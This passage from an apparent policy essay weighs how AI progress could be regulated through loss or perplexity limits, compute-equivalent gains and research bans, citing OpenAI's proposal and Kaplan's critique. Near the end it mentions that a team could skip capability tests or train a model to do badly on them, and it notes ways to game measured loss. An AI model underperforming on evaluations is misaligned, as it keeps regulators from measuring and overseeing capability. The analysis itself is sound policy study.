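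But many people with no special connection to AI make computing cheaper. PyTorch's compiler, which made training 43% faster on average, would have a gain of 1.43. Doubling the speed of a GPU's main memory might have a larger gain, and a cheaper way to cool a data center would also lower the cost of reaching a given loss. Weather forecasters benefit from all three. Legislators could exclude hardware and electricity, but they would find it hard to exclude compilers without also excluding FlashAttention, because both change how a program runs without changing what it calculates.

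### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

The closest existing proposal applies to finished models. In November 2026 Pachocki argued that perplexity could help AI companies compare their models and set shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a suggested measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

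One advantage of a limit on loss over a limit on computation is that it doesn't have to change whenever someone finds a more efficient training method. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Those models would fall below the thresholds in California and New York.

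OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code excluded from their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him but still considers the measure highly useful.

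Cotra and Denain reported for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This sevenfold acceleration does not mean that researchers suddenly became seven times as productive. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a regulator watching the loss of finished models would have noticed some of OpenAI's 2024 research only in 2026.

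The measure may also have exaggerated the change. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which could lower their loss on OpenAI's test without making them better in general. Ivanov found that this mattered little for 19 models with publicly available weights, because their scores on code and ordinary web text were closely related (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*). METR has since offered another hypothesis for why general capability scores show no matching break, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

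### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from his reply, where a higher score on the capability index means a more capable model:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
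| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also warns that companies could change the measured loss through the way they train or test a model. For example, suppose a model's total loss on a text of 1,000 tokens is 900, an average of 0.90 per token. If the developer switches to longer tokens, so that the same text has only 800, equally good prediction gives an average of 1.125. Officials could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but companies could still change the measured loss in other ways. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity,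 because it gives zero probability to any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable.

Finally, a limit on pretraining loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. He suggests tracking several measures instead, including general ability, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress if other kinds of improvement continued. He predicted reasoning models' scores on a general capability index from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models with public weights. A limit would therefore leave about 52% of the usual progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%). He cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies. Under a real limit, they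 would also put more effort into the methods that remained legal.

### From models to papers and theorems

An official can check a perplexity limit by testing the model, without knowing whether its low loss came from more chips, cleaner text or a new optimizer. Under a research ban, an official deciding whether a paper was illegal would need to know how much the paper's idea lowered the loss. That means training a second model without the idea, and choosing its size, data and other methods.

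The two measures can even classify the same result in opposite ways. The architecture in item 6 reaches the same loss with less computation, which is by definition a compute-equivalent gain. But the model's perplexity does not change, so a perplexity limit would not restrict it. A company could spend years reducing the computation needed to reach a permitted loss without crossing the limit, and someone who ignored the limit could then use the company's methods to reach a lower loss.

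The table shows how a law forbidding any measurable gain would apply to four test items. A ban should spare items 4 and 5 and cover items 6 and 8.

| Test item | Fewer operations for the same loss | Lower cost for the same loss | Lower cost for the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Faster matrix routine | Depends on the routine | Covered | Covered |
| 5. Convergence proof | Nothing to measure | Nothing to measure | Nothing to measure |
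| 6. More efficient architecture | Covered | Usually covered | Usually covered |
| 8. General reinforcement-learning recipe | Missed | Missed | Covered |

For item 4, the answer depends on how the routine saves time. A routine that uses memory better, as FlashAttention does, would pass a test that counts operations, because it doesn't save time by reducing their number. A routine that applies Strassen's method once needs seven multiplications where the ordinary method needs eight, a gain of at most a factor of 1.14. Even that saving wouldn't appear in the count if officials used the common formula of six operations per parameter per token, because the formula assumes ordinary matrix multiplication.

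A test based on cost would cover both routines, but requiring a minimum gain could exempt many such routines. AlphaEvolve's routine shortened Gemini's training by 1%, a gain of about 1.01 times. If the minimum were 1.1 times, the programmer could publish it. A routine that shortened training more might exceed the minimum and be banned, no matter how much it also helped people outside AI.

The proof in item 5 has no training loss to measure. Someone can test the optimizer it describes, but the result will depend on the experiment. The polynomials in *The Polar Express* lowered a GPT-2 model's loss by 0.058 after a billion tokens but by only 0.008 after ten billion. With a loss floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093, both taken from Gundlach and colleagues' work on different data, those reductions correspond to gains of roughly 1.5 and 1.09. If the ban covered only gains of at least 1.2, the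 shorter training run would make the polynomials illegal and the longer one would make them legal. The theorem behind them is the same in both cases, and without the GPT-2 experiments there would be no recorded gain.

Item 6 is the easiest to measure because its whole purpose is to reach the same loss with less computation. The cost could still rise if the new architecture ran poorly on existing chips. A law based only on monetary cost would then exempt the architecture until someone wrote faster software for it, and the software would appear to be the advance.

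Item 8 requires a measure of ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the change from conventional models to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although reasoning models cost much more to run. Pretraining loss would show none of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from a capability score instead:

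$$S=k\log C+a$$

Here $S$ is the score, $k$ is the benefit of extra computation, and $a$ rises as methods improve. If the logarithm is natural, a method that raises $a$ by $\Delta$ has a gain of $e^{\Delta/k}$. This measurement includes the reinforcement-learning recipe, but the formula assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. If they also raise $k$, the gain again depends on the size of the model, and the paper leaves measuring that effect to future work.

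A capability score also depends on which tests go into it. The team in item 8 could skip those tests, or could train its model to do badly on them. An official could test the model independently, but if the team published a recipe without a model, someone would first have to train one.
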